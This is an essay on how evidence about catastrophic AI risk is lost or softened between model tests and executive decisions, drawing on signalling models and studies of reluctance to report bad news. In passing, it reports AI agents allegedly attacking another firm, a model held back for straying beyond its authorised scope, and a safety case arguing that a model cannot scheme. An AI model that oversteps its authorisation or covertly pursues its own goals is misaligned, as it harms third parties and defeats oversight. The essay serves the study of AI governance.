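# How information about catastrophic AI risk reaches executives, and where it is lost

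## From a model test to an executive decision

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines these models by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or for the computing power used in training, so the boundary moves as models improve and as developers give them new tools and permissions. Some of these models may be able to contribute to mass harm, for instance by finding ways into well-defended computer networks or by helping someone make a biological weapon. Staff at the companies test for such abilities. The executives who decide what happens to a model usually rely on what other people tell them about the tests, so a company with excellent tests can still make a badly informed decision if the results change before they reach the executives.

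### The decisions and the people who take them

The main decisions are whether to continue a training run, whether to start using a model inside the company, whether to release it, and whether to pause work already under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Internal deployment is the least familiar of these to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper expects the most advanced systems to be used inside the company first, and some never to be released. A company can therefore run a serious risk with a model it has not announced. Training carries its own risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for requiring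 structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally that documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how much risk a system poses, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

Companies do sometimes pause training or hold back a model. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model did not quite meet the bar for staying within the scope of what it was authorised to do (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

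The chief executive or someone in a small group of senior leaders usually makes the decision. A safety advisory group, which is an internal panel, reviews the test reports and makes recommendations. The board of directors or one of its committees oversees the result. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes an arrangement of this kind that OpenAI announced that year, which gives the board a veto. Companies set out such arrangements in a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of capability to safeguards and names who decides.

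### One finding, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether the model could break into computer networks on its own. The company and all its numbers are invented.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. The team picks one with 40 tasks, each a simulated office network, so information about anything those tasks leave out is already lost. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that nobody can feasibly test for every relevant capability, and that developers might not run evaluations for some of them.

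Then the engineers run the test. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through tools, prompts, training and repeated attempts. With one attempt per task, the model solves 9 of the 40. A week later, an engineer gives it better tools and ten attempts, and it solves 21. A team that stopped after the first run would have missed the higher score. Even the better run covers only test conditions. Some problems may appear only in real-world use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model may also acquire new tools or responsibilities after its evaluation, which makes the earlier findings incomplete, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

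Scoring reduces long logs to passes and fails. In four of the tasks it failed in the stronger run, the model had found the way in and then stalled because the simulated server crashed. These count as fails under the rules of the test, but anyone who sees only the total will not know how close the model came. The people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who built it, and Schuett argues that their incentive to ship quickly may also lead them, consciously or not, to play down worrying results.

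Now the team has to decide what 21 out of 40 means. It compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of capability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels: High, for a capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for one that could open unprecedented new pathways. Neither definition includes a test score, so somebody has to judge whether a result meets it, and that judgement can change with more testing. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities; by 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model had reached the Critical threshold. In the invented company, the team argues for an afternoon and settles on "approaching the threshold, but below it", although two of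 the six people in the room disagree.

Someone then has to condense sixty pages into one, and leaves out the crashed servers and the afternoon's argument. This is organisational filtering, the loss or softening of information as people summarise it and pass it through layers and teams, whether or not anyone intends it. Selective reporting, by contrast, is passing on some true findings and leaving out others, so that the whole misleads. A manager who quotes 9 out of 40 and omits 21 because the launch is close has reported selectively, but a tired analyst who copies the figure from the first results file has not. Both could produce the same page, which is one reason intent is hard to establish from documents afterwards.

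The safety advisory group reviews that page and can ask for the full results, but it has to suspect that there is something to ask about. The link between evidence and the decision it is supposed to support can also be lost at this point. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own goals. The reviewers could not tell from the published documents whether the company had used the argument in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. People inside the company may have known.

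The head of safety then has ten minutes to brief the chief executive, using a slide with the line "Cyber: below threshold". If the board hears about the matter at all, it probably hears the chief executive's summary. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what executives give them, and Schuett warns that executives may give them what they think the board wants to hear.

Finally, the chief executive decides, considering that line, the release date, the cost of delay and what competitors are doing. The company publishes the model with a system card, which is a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Outsiders tend to rely on system cards because they have little else. But a system card is written for the public and may differ from what the chief executive read before deciding.

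Reporting gets less attention in AI risk management than one might expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems from risk planning to mitigation, but leaves out communication, recording and reporting to keep the scope manageable. Those activities make up most of what happens between a model's test score and an executive's decision.

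### Detection, transmission and action

When a company goes ahead with a model it should have held back, the fault can lie in different places. The same invented company can illustrate them.

- A *detection failure* means that nobody in the company knew, because nobody measured or noticed the danger. The team tests the model on office networks and never on the controllers that run water plants, where it happens to be much better.
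- A *transmission failure* means that someone in the company knew, but the decision maker did not hear of it or did not get the meaning. The engineer's 21 out of 40 sits in an appendix, and the chief executive sees 9 out of 40.
- A *failure to act* means that the decision maker knew and did not change course. The chief executive hears the higher figure, understands it, and releases the model on schedule because a rival is about to release its own.

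The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common, and a reformer who misdiagnoses the problem can spend years on the wrong one. For the water-plant controllers, the company needs better tests, or outside testers who would think of something its own staff did not. The buried appendix is a problem of escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. A direct line from the engineer to the advisory group might fix it, as might an auditor who compares the slide with the logs. None of these measures would help with the chief executive who already knows. In that case, someone has to change what the chief executive stands to gain or lose, or give another person the power to say no.

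Real cases are less clear-cut. An executive may make it known that they don't want bad news, then truthfully say that nobody brought any. That looks like a transmission failure, but the executive caused it. An executive may also receive a phrase such as "elevated risk" without knowing what it implies. By the definition above, this counts as a transmission failure too, even though the words arrived.

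Documents written after an incident often leave unclear what kind of failure occurred. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents attacked another firm, Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble in the weeks before the attack. Missing the signs would be a detection failure, but if someone saw and ignored them, it matters a great deal who that person was and how senior they were.

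### Why catastrophic risk is harder to report than a product fault

By contrast, when an app crashes on certain phones, users complain, an engineer counts the crashes, and the manager can compare the count with last month's and with the cost of a repair. The problem then reaches an executive as a crash count, with earlier counts for comparison.

AI catastrophes have no such history. Many of the risks are unprecedented, as Schuett notes, and with so little past data, developers often have to rely on forecasts. An engineer who thinks a model has become dangerous cannot point to the last five models that scored 21 out of 40 and say what happened with them.

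Experts also disagree publicly about the danger. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus. In September 2026, according to CBS News, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed "doomsday narratives". A manager who softens an engineer's warning may therefore be acting in good faith, because they agree with the less worried experts. This makes filtering much harder to spot than it would be with crash counts, which a manager could soften only by falsifying them.

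False alarms are also expensive. OpenAI's tighter security rules after the July incident brought significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing costs of the activity it covered. The company judged these precautions worthwhile, but an employee whose mistaken warning led to similar ones would have to answer for the wasted money and time. Even a correct warning may not help the employee much, because if the company heeds it and no catastrophe happens, it is hard to show that one would have happened otherwise.

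### Are executives uninformed, or informed and undeterred?

One view of why a company might go ahead with a dangerous model is that its executives are poorly informed. Schuett makes this argument about boards, describing a principal-agent problem in which directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives who manage it have the information. Something similar could be true between executives and their technical staff. If this view is right, executives who saw what the engineers saw would often decide differently.

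Much supports the rival view that executives know enough, and that competition and incentives explain what they do. Executives discuss the dangers openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the industry needs to slow down. They also have strong reasons to carry on regardless. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company can use its models to automate its own research and extend its lead. The California Attorney General goes further, alleging that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards because its culture put growth before safety. No court has yet tested these claims. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major laboratory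 has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since.

A chief executive can sincerely believe that AI might end in catastrophe without knowing that a particular model solved 21 tasks in a recent test, so public statements about danger don't show that executives are well informed. The two views also overlap, because incentives can affect the information executives receive. Schuett argues that because a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. An executive who receives that conclusion is badly informed because of competition.

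Separating the two views would require a case where executives learn something new while their incentives stay the same. If they change course, they probably lacked information before. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is consistent with either view. It followed the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might be over the Critical threshold, which gave executives new information, but the incident also changed their incentives by putting the company under public scrutiny.

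## Formal models of how reports lose information

Economists have built many models of what happens when one person has the information and another makes the decision. They specify what each person knows and wants, then work out what each would say and do. This can prove that information would be lost under those assumptions even if nobody were careless, but it doesn't show how often that happens in real companies. Only the last model below, which is informal, is about AI.

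*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of strategic communication into cheap talk, where an adviser can say anything, true or false, and verifiable disclosure, where she can withhold findings but can't lie about them. Both occur in an AI company. A report that a model is "below the threshold" is close to cheap talk because it rests on a judgement that the executive can't easily check, while a test log is closer to verifiable disclosure.

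### An adviser who wants a milder response

The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the model, an adviser knows something the executive does not. She sends a message, and the executive acts on it. Their interests overlap but are not identical, and both know by how much they differ.

Suppose the risk from a new AI model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Responses range from 0, releasing the model without precautions, to 1, shutting the project down. The executive wants the response to equal the risk. The adviser agrees that riskier models need stronger responses, but she always wants the response to be 0.1 lower than the executive does, perhaps because delays burden her team. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one they wanted.

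She can't credibly report the exact number. If the executive believed her, she would report a risk of 0.8 as 0.7 and get the response she wanted. An executive who knew this would add the 0.1 back, so she would take off 0.2 instead, and so on.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the adviser reports only "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the executive responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.35 or 0.85. An adviser who has found a risk of exactly 0.7 would like a response of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. She prefers 0.35 if the risk is lower and 0.85 if it is higher, so she reports truthfully. A cutoff of 0.5 would not work, because the responses would then be 0.25 and 0.75. An adviser who had found a risk of 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so she would falsely report "below 0.5".

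*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives the general rule for an adviser who wants a stronger response than the executive does. If she wants a milder response, the rule is reversed, and each range of risk is shorter by 4*b* than the range below it, where *b* is the difference between the responses they want. With two messages, the boundary between the ranges is at ½ + 2*b*, which is 0.7 when *b* is 0.1. A third range would then have negative length, so she can send at most two distinct messages. When *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary reaches 1, the upper range disappears, and she can say nothing credible. In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, which allows up to three messages when *b* is 0.05 and seven when it is 0.01. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist,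 but the theorem is correct.

Advice of this kind still reduces the executive's average squared error, from 0.083 with no advice to 0.031 with the two messages. But the reassuring message is much vaguer than the alarming one. "Below 0.7" covers both a risk of 0.05 and a risk of 0.65, and the executive responds to both with 0.35. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk*, compares such messages to a manager's report that "the project is going well" with no details.

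The adviser also loses. Her average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if she could commit to telling the truth. The executive would do better to let her make the decision, because she would always choose a response 0.1 too low, for a squared error of 0.01. This result calls for caution because the model treats overreaction and underreaction as equally bad. An executive worried about catastrophe might not accept a response that was always too weak, however small the error.

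In complex settings, an executive may unintentionally hand over the decision to an adviser. Aybas and Callander (2024) study decisions with many possible actions and much uncertainty in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*. They find an equilibrium in which the outcome is exactly what the adviser would have chosen with full authority. They describe this as efficient, but the outcome depends on who the adviser is, since a head of safety and a head of product would choose differently.

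Many decisions about AI models are also closer to yes or no than to a sliding scale, and Smith shows that this gives a biased adviser more power over the result. Suppose the executive wants to hold back any model with a risk above 0.5, while the adviser, with her bias of 0.1, wants to hold back only those above 0.6. The models she recommends releasing have an average risk of 0.3, so the executive is right to follow her advice. But he would have held back those with a risk between 0.5 and 0.6 if he had known their risk. With a bias of 0.3, she recommends releasing every model with a risk up to 0.8, and he still follows her because the average risk is 0.4. On a sliding scale, an adviser with that much bias could have told him nothing. A company that allowed staged releases might therefore lose less to a biased adviser than one that decides only whether to release.

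Cheap talk can also fail when nobody is biased. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser puts nothing useful in the message and the executive ignores it, even if they want the same thing. For example, staff who expect the chief executive to ignore the safety report have no reason to write it carefully, which gives the chief executive good reason to ignore it.

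In other versions of the model, more information gets through. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which an adviser who can't credibly report the size of either of two risks may still be credible about which is larger. For example, a manager who wants a mild response to everything has no particular reason to lie about whether the cyber risk is worse than the biological one. A second adviser may also help. If both advisers know the risk and report separately, the executive can threaten to respond to any disagreement with an action they both dislike, and each then does best to tell the truth as long as the other does. The simplest version assumes that one action is always the worst for both advisers, which Wolitzky cautions isn't necessarily realistic. In an AI company, the executive might threaten a long pause whenever the safety and product teams disagree, but a safety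 team that exaggerates would welcome the pause.

In all these models, the executive knows exactly how biased the adviser is. A chief executive who has worked with an adviser for a month doesn't know this, and may correct for the bias by the wrong amount or not at all.

### Findings that can be checked

Suppose a manager can show the executive a genuine test log or withhold it, but can't forge one. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why bad news should still reach the executive.

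Suppose a test grades a model's danger from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, and the manager wants the executive to think the danger is as low as possible. If managers always stayed silent, the executive would assume the average, 3, so a manager with a 1 or a 2 would do better to show the test log. Silence would then mean a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so a manager with a 3 would show the log too. The remaining grades, 4 and 5, average 4.5, so a manager with a 4 would also show it. Only a manager with a 5 has nothing to gain from showing the log, so the executive can infer a 5 from silence. Milgrom's example is a salesman whose customers assume that any information he withholds is unfavourable to his product.

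The argument holds only if the executive thinks through all these steps, which people in laboratory experiments don't always do. The manager must also always want the danger to look lower, and everyone must agree on which results are worse. Most importantly, the executive must know that there is a result to show.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts partly because investors can't tell whether they have any. The same problem arises when an executive can't tell whether anyone ran a test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone did. An executive who hears nothing should then estimate the danger at about 3.4. A manager with a 3 still shows the log, because 3 looks better than 3.4, but one with a 4 or a 5 keeps quiet, because the executive can't distinguish them from a manager who has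 nothing to report.

If the executive is 90% sure that there was a test, only a manager with a 5, the worst result, stays silent, and silence raises the executive's estimate to 4.3. A central record of every test run, even without the results, would therefore lead managers to disclose some bad news. As the executive becomes more certain that a test took place, the worst result is the last that managers disclose, so the record has to be close to complete.

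Outside information can have a similar effect. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news independently. If the managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. In the example, a worrying report from an outside tester might make the executive suspect a 4.5, and a manager with a 4 would then produce the log. The executive would learn both the grade and that the manager had withheld it.

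*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) examines whether sellers test too much or too little when tests and reports are costly. A manager who expects to have to report every result may prefer not to run a test, particularly an expensive one. Stricter reporting rules could therefore leave a risk undetected that would otherwise have been detected but not reported, unless the company also makes the tests compulsory.

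### What an executive should conclude from silence

Warnings can also be lost when nobody strategically withholds them, because they pass through many people. Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that each level of a company carries out only a fraction of what the level above intends. The fractions multiply, so the total loss grows with every level, and Williamson used this to explain why firms don't grow without limit. He was mainly concerned with control from the top, but the same multiplication applies to warnings on their way up.

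Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. (These numbers are invented, and the real error rates of AI evaluations are much harder to establish.) Out of 1,000 models, the test misses 40 of the 100 dangerous ones and clears 855 of the 900 safe ones. An executive therefore sees a clean result for 895 models, 40 of which are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 4.5%.

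If four layers of management separate the test from the executive, and each passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, only 41% of warnings reach the executive. About 25 of the 60 correct warnings arrive. The executive receives no warning about 75 dangerous models and about 882 safe ones, so the absence of a warning now lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to 7.9%.

If the executive assumes that silence means a clean test, and is willing to accept a 5% risk, he will go ahead with models that he would have stopped if he had accounted for the layers. He also can't spot the problem by checking the warnings he receives, because the layers drop correct warnings and false alarms at the same rate. Fewer warnings arrive, but 57% of them are correct, the same share as if there were no layers.

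Improving the test would help less than removing the layers. Even if the test caught every dangerous model, an executive who heard no warning through four layers would still face a 6.3% chance that the model was dangerous. With the mediocre test and results sent straight to the executive, that chance would be 4.5%. Adding a second, separate chain of four layers would raise the share of warnings that reach the executive from 41% to 65%, and cutting the chain to one layer would raise it to 80%.

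These figures assume that each layer drops warnings independently. In a real company, the losses could be smaller if a warning that has convinced one sceptical manager convinces the next more easily, or larger if the managers all share the same reason for doubting it.

The choice of test can also lose information. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with Bayesian persuasion, a model by Kamenica and Gentzkow in which the sender commits in advance to how she will turn facts into messages. Designing a test is such a commitment. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and an executive who understands the test perfectly releases a model only if its chance of being dangerous is 5% or less. A designer who wanted as many releases as possible would build a test that never flags a safe model and catches only 53% of the dangerous ones. A model that passed would then have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the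 executive would release almost 95% of all models, including nearly half of the dangerous ones. He would have learned more from a better test, but the designer had no reason to build one. The information is lost even though nobody lied to him or hid anything.

### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains how a company that rewards hard work can end up with dishonest reports. A manager wants to know whether a subordinate has investigated a question carefully but can't observe the effort. The manager has a rough impression of the answer, and a careful investigation should usually produce a similar one, so the manager rewards reports that match. A subordinate who has some idea of the manager's impression then adjusts the report to be closer to it.

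In the invented company from the previous section, an engineer finds that the model solves 21 of 40 tasks, but knows that the head of safety expects about 10. A report of 21 might look like a mistake in the set-up, so the engineer gives more weight to a weaker run or describes the stronger one as preliminary. The head of safety sees that the report matches the estimate and becomes more confident in it, although the estimate partly shaped the report.

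Stronger rewards encourage more effort but also more conformity, and Prendergast concludes that a company may do better to weaken the link between evaluation and pay in order to get honest reports. The model assumes that a subordinate can guess the manager's opinion, which is easy when executives talk in public about how safe their AI models are. It also assumes that the manager has no better way to judge the work than to compare the report with their own opinion. A manager who could rerun the test would not have to rely on that comparison.

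### The case for passing up less

Some filtering is necessary, because no chief executive could read every test log. Luis Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, treats a hierarchy as a way to use scarce knowledge and time. Workers learn to deal with common problems and pass on the ones they can't solve. Specialists above them solve what they can and pass on the rest. The people at the top see only the exceptional problems, where their time is most useful. On this view, a company is badly organised if its chief executive hears about every flagged test.

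Suppose instead that each of the four layers in the example recognises mistakes well, passing on 95% of correct warnings but only half of the false alarms. Of the original 105 warnings per 1,000 models, about 49 correct ones and 3 false ones reach the executive. Those warnings are correct 95% of the time, compared with 57% for the raw test results. When no warning arrives, the chance that a model is dangerous is 5.4%, slightly higher than the 4.5% with no layers. Many executives would accept that increase, since they are far more likely to act on an alarm that is nearly always right.

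Filtering depends on each layer being able to tell the warnings it can handle from those it should pass up. Garicano's model assumes that people recognise when a problem is beyond them and that everyone works towards the same goal. But a new kind of dangerous behaviour may look like a familiar crash, so the engineer fixes it and reports nothing. As the previous section described, AI companies also have few past catastrophes to teach managers which warnings to trust. This seems to me the weakest point in applying the model to catastrophic risk, though it isn't a reason to stop filtering routine results.

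### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Kovarik, 2025) applies some of these ideas to AI companies. Kovarik argues that for a company that cared only about its finances, the end of the world would be no worse than bankruptcy. If such a company had to choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share, the gamble would be better financially, since a 10% chance of losing everything costs less on average than a certain loss of 20%. Kovarik then asks how a company could take the gamble even if every employee would rather not.

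Hiring can filter out information before anyone reports it. Suppose the true risk is 10% and people's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If only people who put the risk below 5% want to join, or get through the interviews, the average estimate inside the company will be 2.5%. Even if all of them report honestly, the chief executive will get a figure that is a quarter of the true risk. Removing layers of management or protecting whistleblowers wouldn't fix this, because the people with higher estimates don't work there.

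Information can also stay in separate parts of the company. If recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know a different one, nobody sees the danger. Kovarik adds that one team could even understand the risk without that knowledge spreading, provided the team remains isolated and its members leave before they make friends elsewhere in the company. Nobody has to plan this, since underfunding the team by accident would be enough.

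Kovarik's other mechanisms would work even on fully informed staff. An employee who objects may lose their job to someone who complies, and the objection then achieves nothing. Unless employees can coordinate, each has a reason to go along. These mechanisms are closer to the view that people in AI companies know enough and go ahead regardless. Kovarik offers the list as proof that such a company is possible, and says that these forces might even push real companies towards responsible behaviour overall.

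A commenter who works at OpenAI guessed in reply which mechanisms matter there. They thought selective hiring was "very real". They said many people who worry about extinction from advanced AI refuse to join the company, and those who care a lot often find the work stressful and leave. They estimated that the vast majority of staff don't regard extinction as a serious possibility.

The commenter was much less convinced that isolated teams explained the problem. They thought compartmentalisation was probably not a big part of the explanation, at least not yet, and doubted that it determined whether many people worried. Teams in a large company don't talk to each other by default, and getting them to talk is often not enough to change what they do. Such changes take a lot of work from higher up. The commenter knew of only one person who had arguably lost their job for acting on such beliefs,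 and the circumstances were complicated. Most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy.

The commenter also described an incentive that Kovarik's post mentions only briefly, which is that safety work gets a large boost if researchers can argue that it will improve the models' abilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. This affects what the company learns in the first place, since fewer people will study dangers unconnected to a product. Another commenter argued that many employees accept the risks because they expect a less responsible company to take over if theirs fails. More accurate reports about their own model would not change that belief.

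One employee's impressions are weak evidence about a company that the same commenter said was roughly doubling in size every year. But they count against the more conspiratorial reading of Kovarik's argument, in which a company deliberately keeps its staff apart, and they make selective hiring look more important than it does in most discussions of reporting. Another commenter asked people with experience of AI companies how often risk teams soften their assessments when they talk to colleagues outside the team. The models can't be used to answer this, because each of them assumes how people behave when they have bad news to report.

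## Experiments and surveys on reporting bad news

Since 1970, psychologists have studied how people pass on bad news. Management researchers later studied how staff report to executives, and economists studied how people interpret silence. Hardly any of this work took place in an AI company, and many of the participants were students, so it is better evidence about people in general than about AI companies.

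### The MUM effect

In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) told students in a laboratory that another participant, Glen, should phone home. Some students heard that there was good news for him, and others that there was bad news. When Glen arrived, the students were more willing to tell him which kind of news it was if it was good. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

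The researchers wanted to know whether bad news alone was enough to make people hesitate. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed the experiment to exclude other explanations, such as the recipient's past behaviour, a working relationship, a personal connection to the message, or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. An engineer with a worrying test result may face all of these. They may have helped build the model, and the person they tell may decide their bonus. But unlike the students, the engineer has a duty to report the result as part of the job.

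All but one of the students passed on the message once Glen prompted them, according to *Behaviour Change*, a student's blog post about the experiment (Vaswani, 2014). If employees behave similarly, an executive could learn a lot just by asking.

Later researchers have replicated the effect several times, and *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) calls it robust. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) reports a timed experiment in which 165 pairs of women, either close friends or strangers, shared good or bad news. The effect appeared in both groups, with no detectable difference between them.

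The reason people hesitate is less clear. The data from the 165 pairs best fitted self-presentation, which is worry about how one will look. But *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, pointed to a private fear of distressing the recipient. Participants were just as reluctant by text message or email as face to face. Anonymous reporting should help a lot if self-presentation is the main reason, but less if people mainly fear distressing the recipient.

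A field experiment suggests that anonymity does not fully remove people's reluctance to pass on bad news. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for the addressee, either important or trivial. The people who found the cards were anonymous, so nobody could have blamed them for failing to return one. They still returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid.

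People are more willing to share bad news with bystanders than with the person it concerns, according to Tesser and Rosen's *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1975). A warning can therefore be common knowledge among colleagues before any executive hears it. After Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic, one employee wrote "It's what we've all been saying" in a staff group chat described in the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The chat does not show whether the employees had also said it to their managers.

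### Status reports on software projects

The closest parallel to an AI company's internal reports may be the status reports that software project managers send to executives, which Mark Keil and his colleagues have studied for more than two decades. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed 56 project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*. By the managers' own account, 60% of status reports were biased, and twice as many of these were too optimistic as too pessimistic.

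Snow and colleagues then allowed for the managers' honest mistakes about how their projects were going, and estimated that only 10–15% of the biased reports were accurate. Those reports were accurate only because a pessimistic bias happened to cancel out a mistake. The managers biased their reports about as often on high-risk projects as on low-risk ones. This suggests that people may not report more honestly when more is at stake, although the stakes in a software project are mostly financial. The sample was also small, and people may not describe their own dishonesty accurately.

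An executive's relationship with a project manager may affect what the manager reports. In *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed 561 project managers and linked optimistic reporting to the executive's power over the manager and to how much the manager trusted the executive. The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot show whether distrust or optimistic reporting came first. A manager who hides problems from an executive may come to distrust that executive as a result.

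Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001), Smith, Keil and Depledge asked people to imagine working on a failing project and say whether they would report the problem. In their model, someone who notices a problem must judge that it ought to be reported, then feel personally responsible for reporting it, and then overcome their reluctance. Even if everyone agrees that a problem is serious, it can go unreported because no one feels responsible for reporting it. In an AI company, for example, a product engineer might see a model do something alarming and assume that the safety team already knows.

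Blame also affects whether people report bad news. In *Reporting Bad News on Software Projects*, Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) gave some participants in the United States and South Korea a chance to shift the blame for a project's problem. The Americans were more willing to report bad news when they had this chance, but the effect among the Koreans was not statistically significant. An engineer might therefore report a flaw in a contractor's test more readily than the same flaw in their own. These experiments measure what people say they would do in an imaginary project, and the participants' jobs were not at risk.

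In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), Keil, Smith, Iacovou and Thompson summarized their work on the subject and concluded that executives cannot rely on staff to report problems accurately, and that executives often ignore bad news when they do receive it. The second finding supports the view that better information would not always change the decision.

### Why employees stay silent

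Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of looking bad, for instance as a troublemaker, and damaging relationships as a result. Others expected punishment or thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to matter, but later research has repeatedly found the same reasons.

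The interviewees were especially reluctant to discuss a colleague's or boss's competence. Much of the bad news about an AI model involves someone's competence. "The model may be dangerous" sounds like a technical finding, but saying "the safeguard doesn't work" criticizes whoever built it, and saying "we tested it badly" criticizes the testing team.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, found that people often follow unspoken rules about when it is safe to speak. They began with 190 interviews at a high-technology company and identified five such rules:

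- Don't criticise something that the boss may have helped create.
- Don't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

In later surveys, Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped to explain silence even after they accounted for other influences, such as the work environment. Employees may bring them from a previous job and stay silent under a new boss who would welcome criticism. An executive who sincerely invites criticism may therefore still hear very little.

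The rule about solid data is a particular problem for AI catastrophes, which have no track record. A worried engineer who follows the rule would wait for solid evidence, and by then the company may have released the model.

Fear only partly explains why people don't report bad news. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, combined results from many earlier studies and found that speaking up and holding back are not simply opposites. Speaking up depended more on whether people thought it would have an effect, while holding back depended more on whether they felt safe. A company that protects staff from retaliation but never acts on their reports might therefore still hear little from them.

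### How people interpret silence

When a report contains no bad news, the executive has to decide what that means. According to disclosure theory, an executive who knows that staff are withholding a result should assume the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for more accurate ones.

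Senders generally showed high numbers and hid low ones. Receivers who saw nothing guessed too high on average, because many did not realise how low the hidden numbers were likely to be. The senders' expectations about the receivers were accurate on average, so they had good reason to hide low numbers. Receivers guessed more accurately when the experimenters told them the true number after each round. Executives rarely get this feedback, because an unreported result often stays unreported unless something goes wrong.

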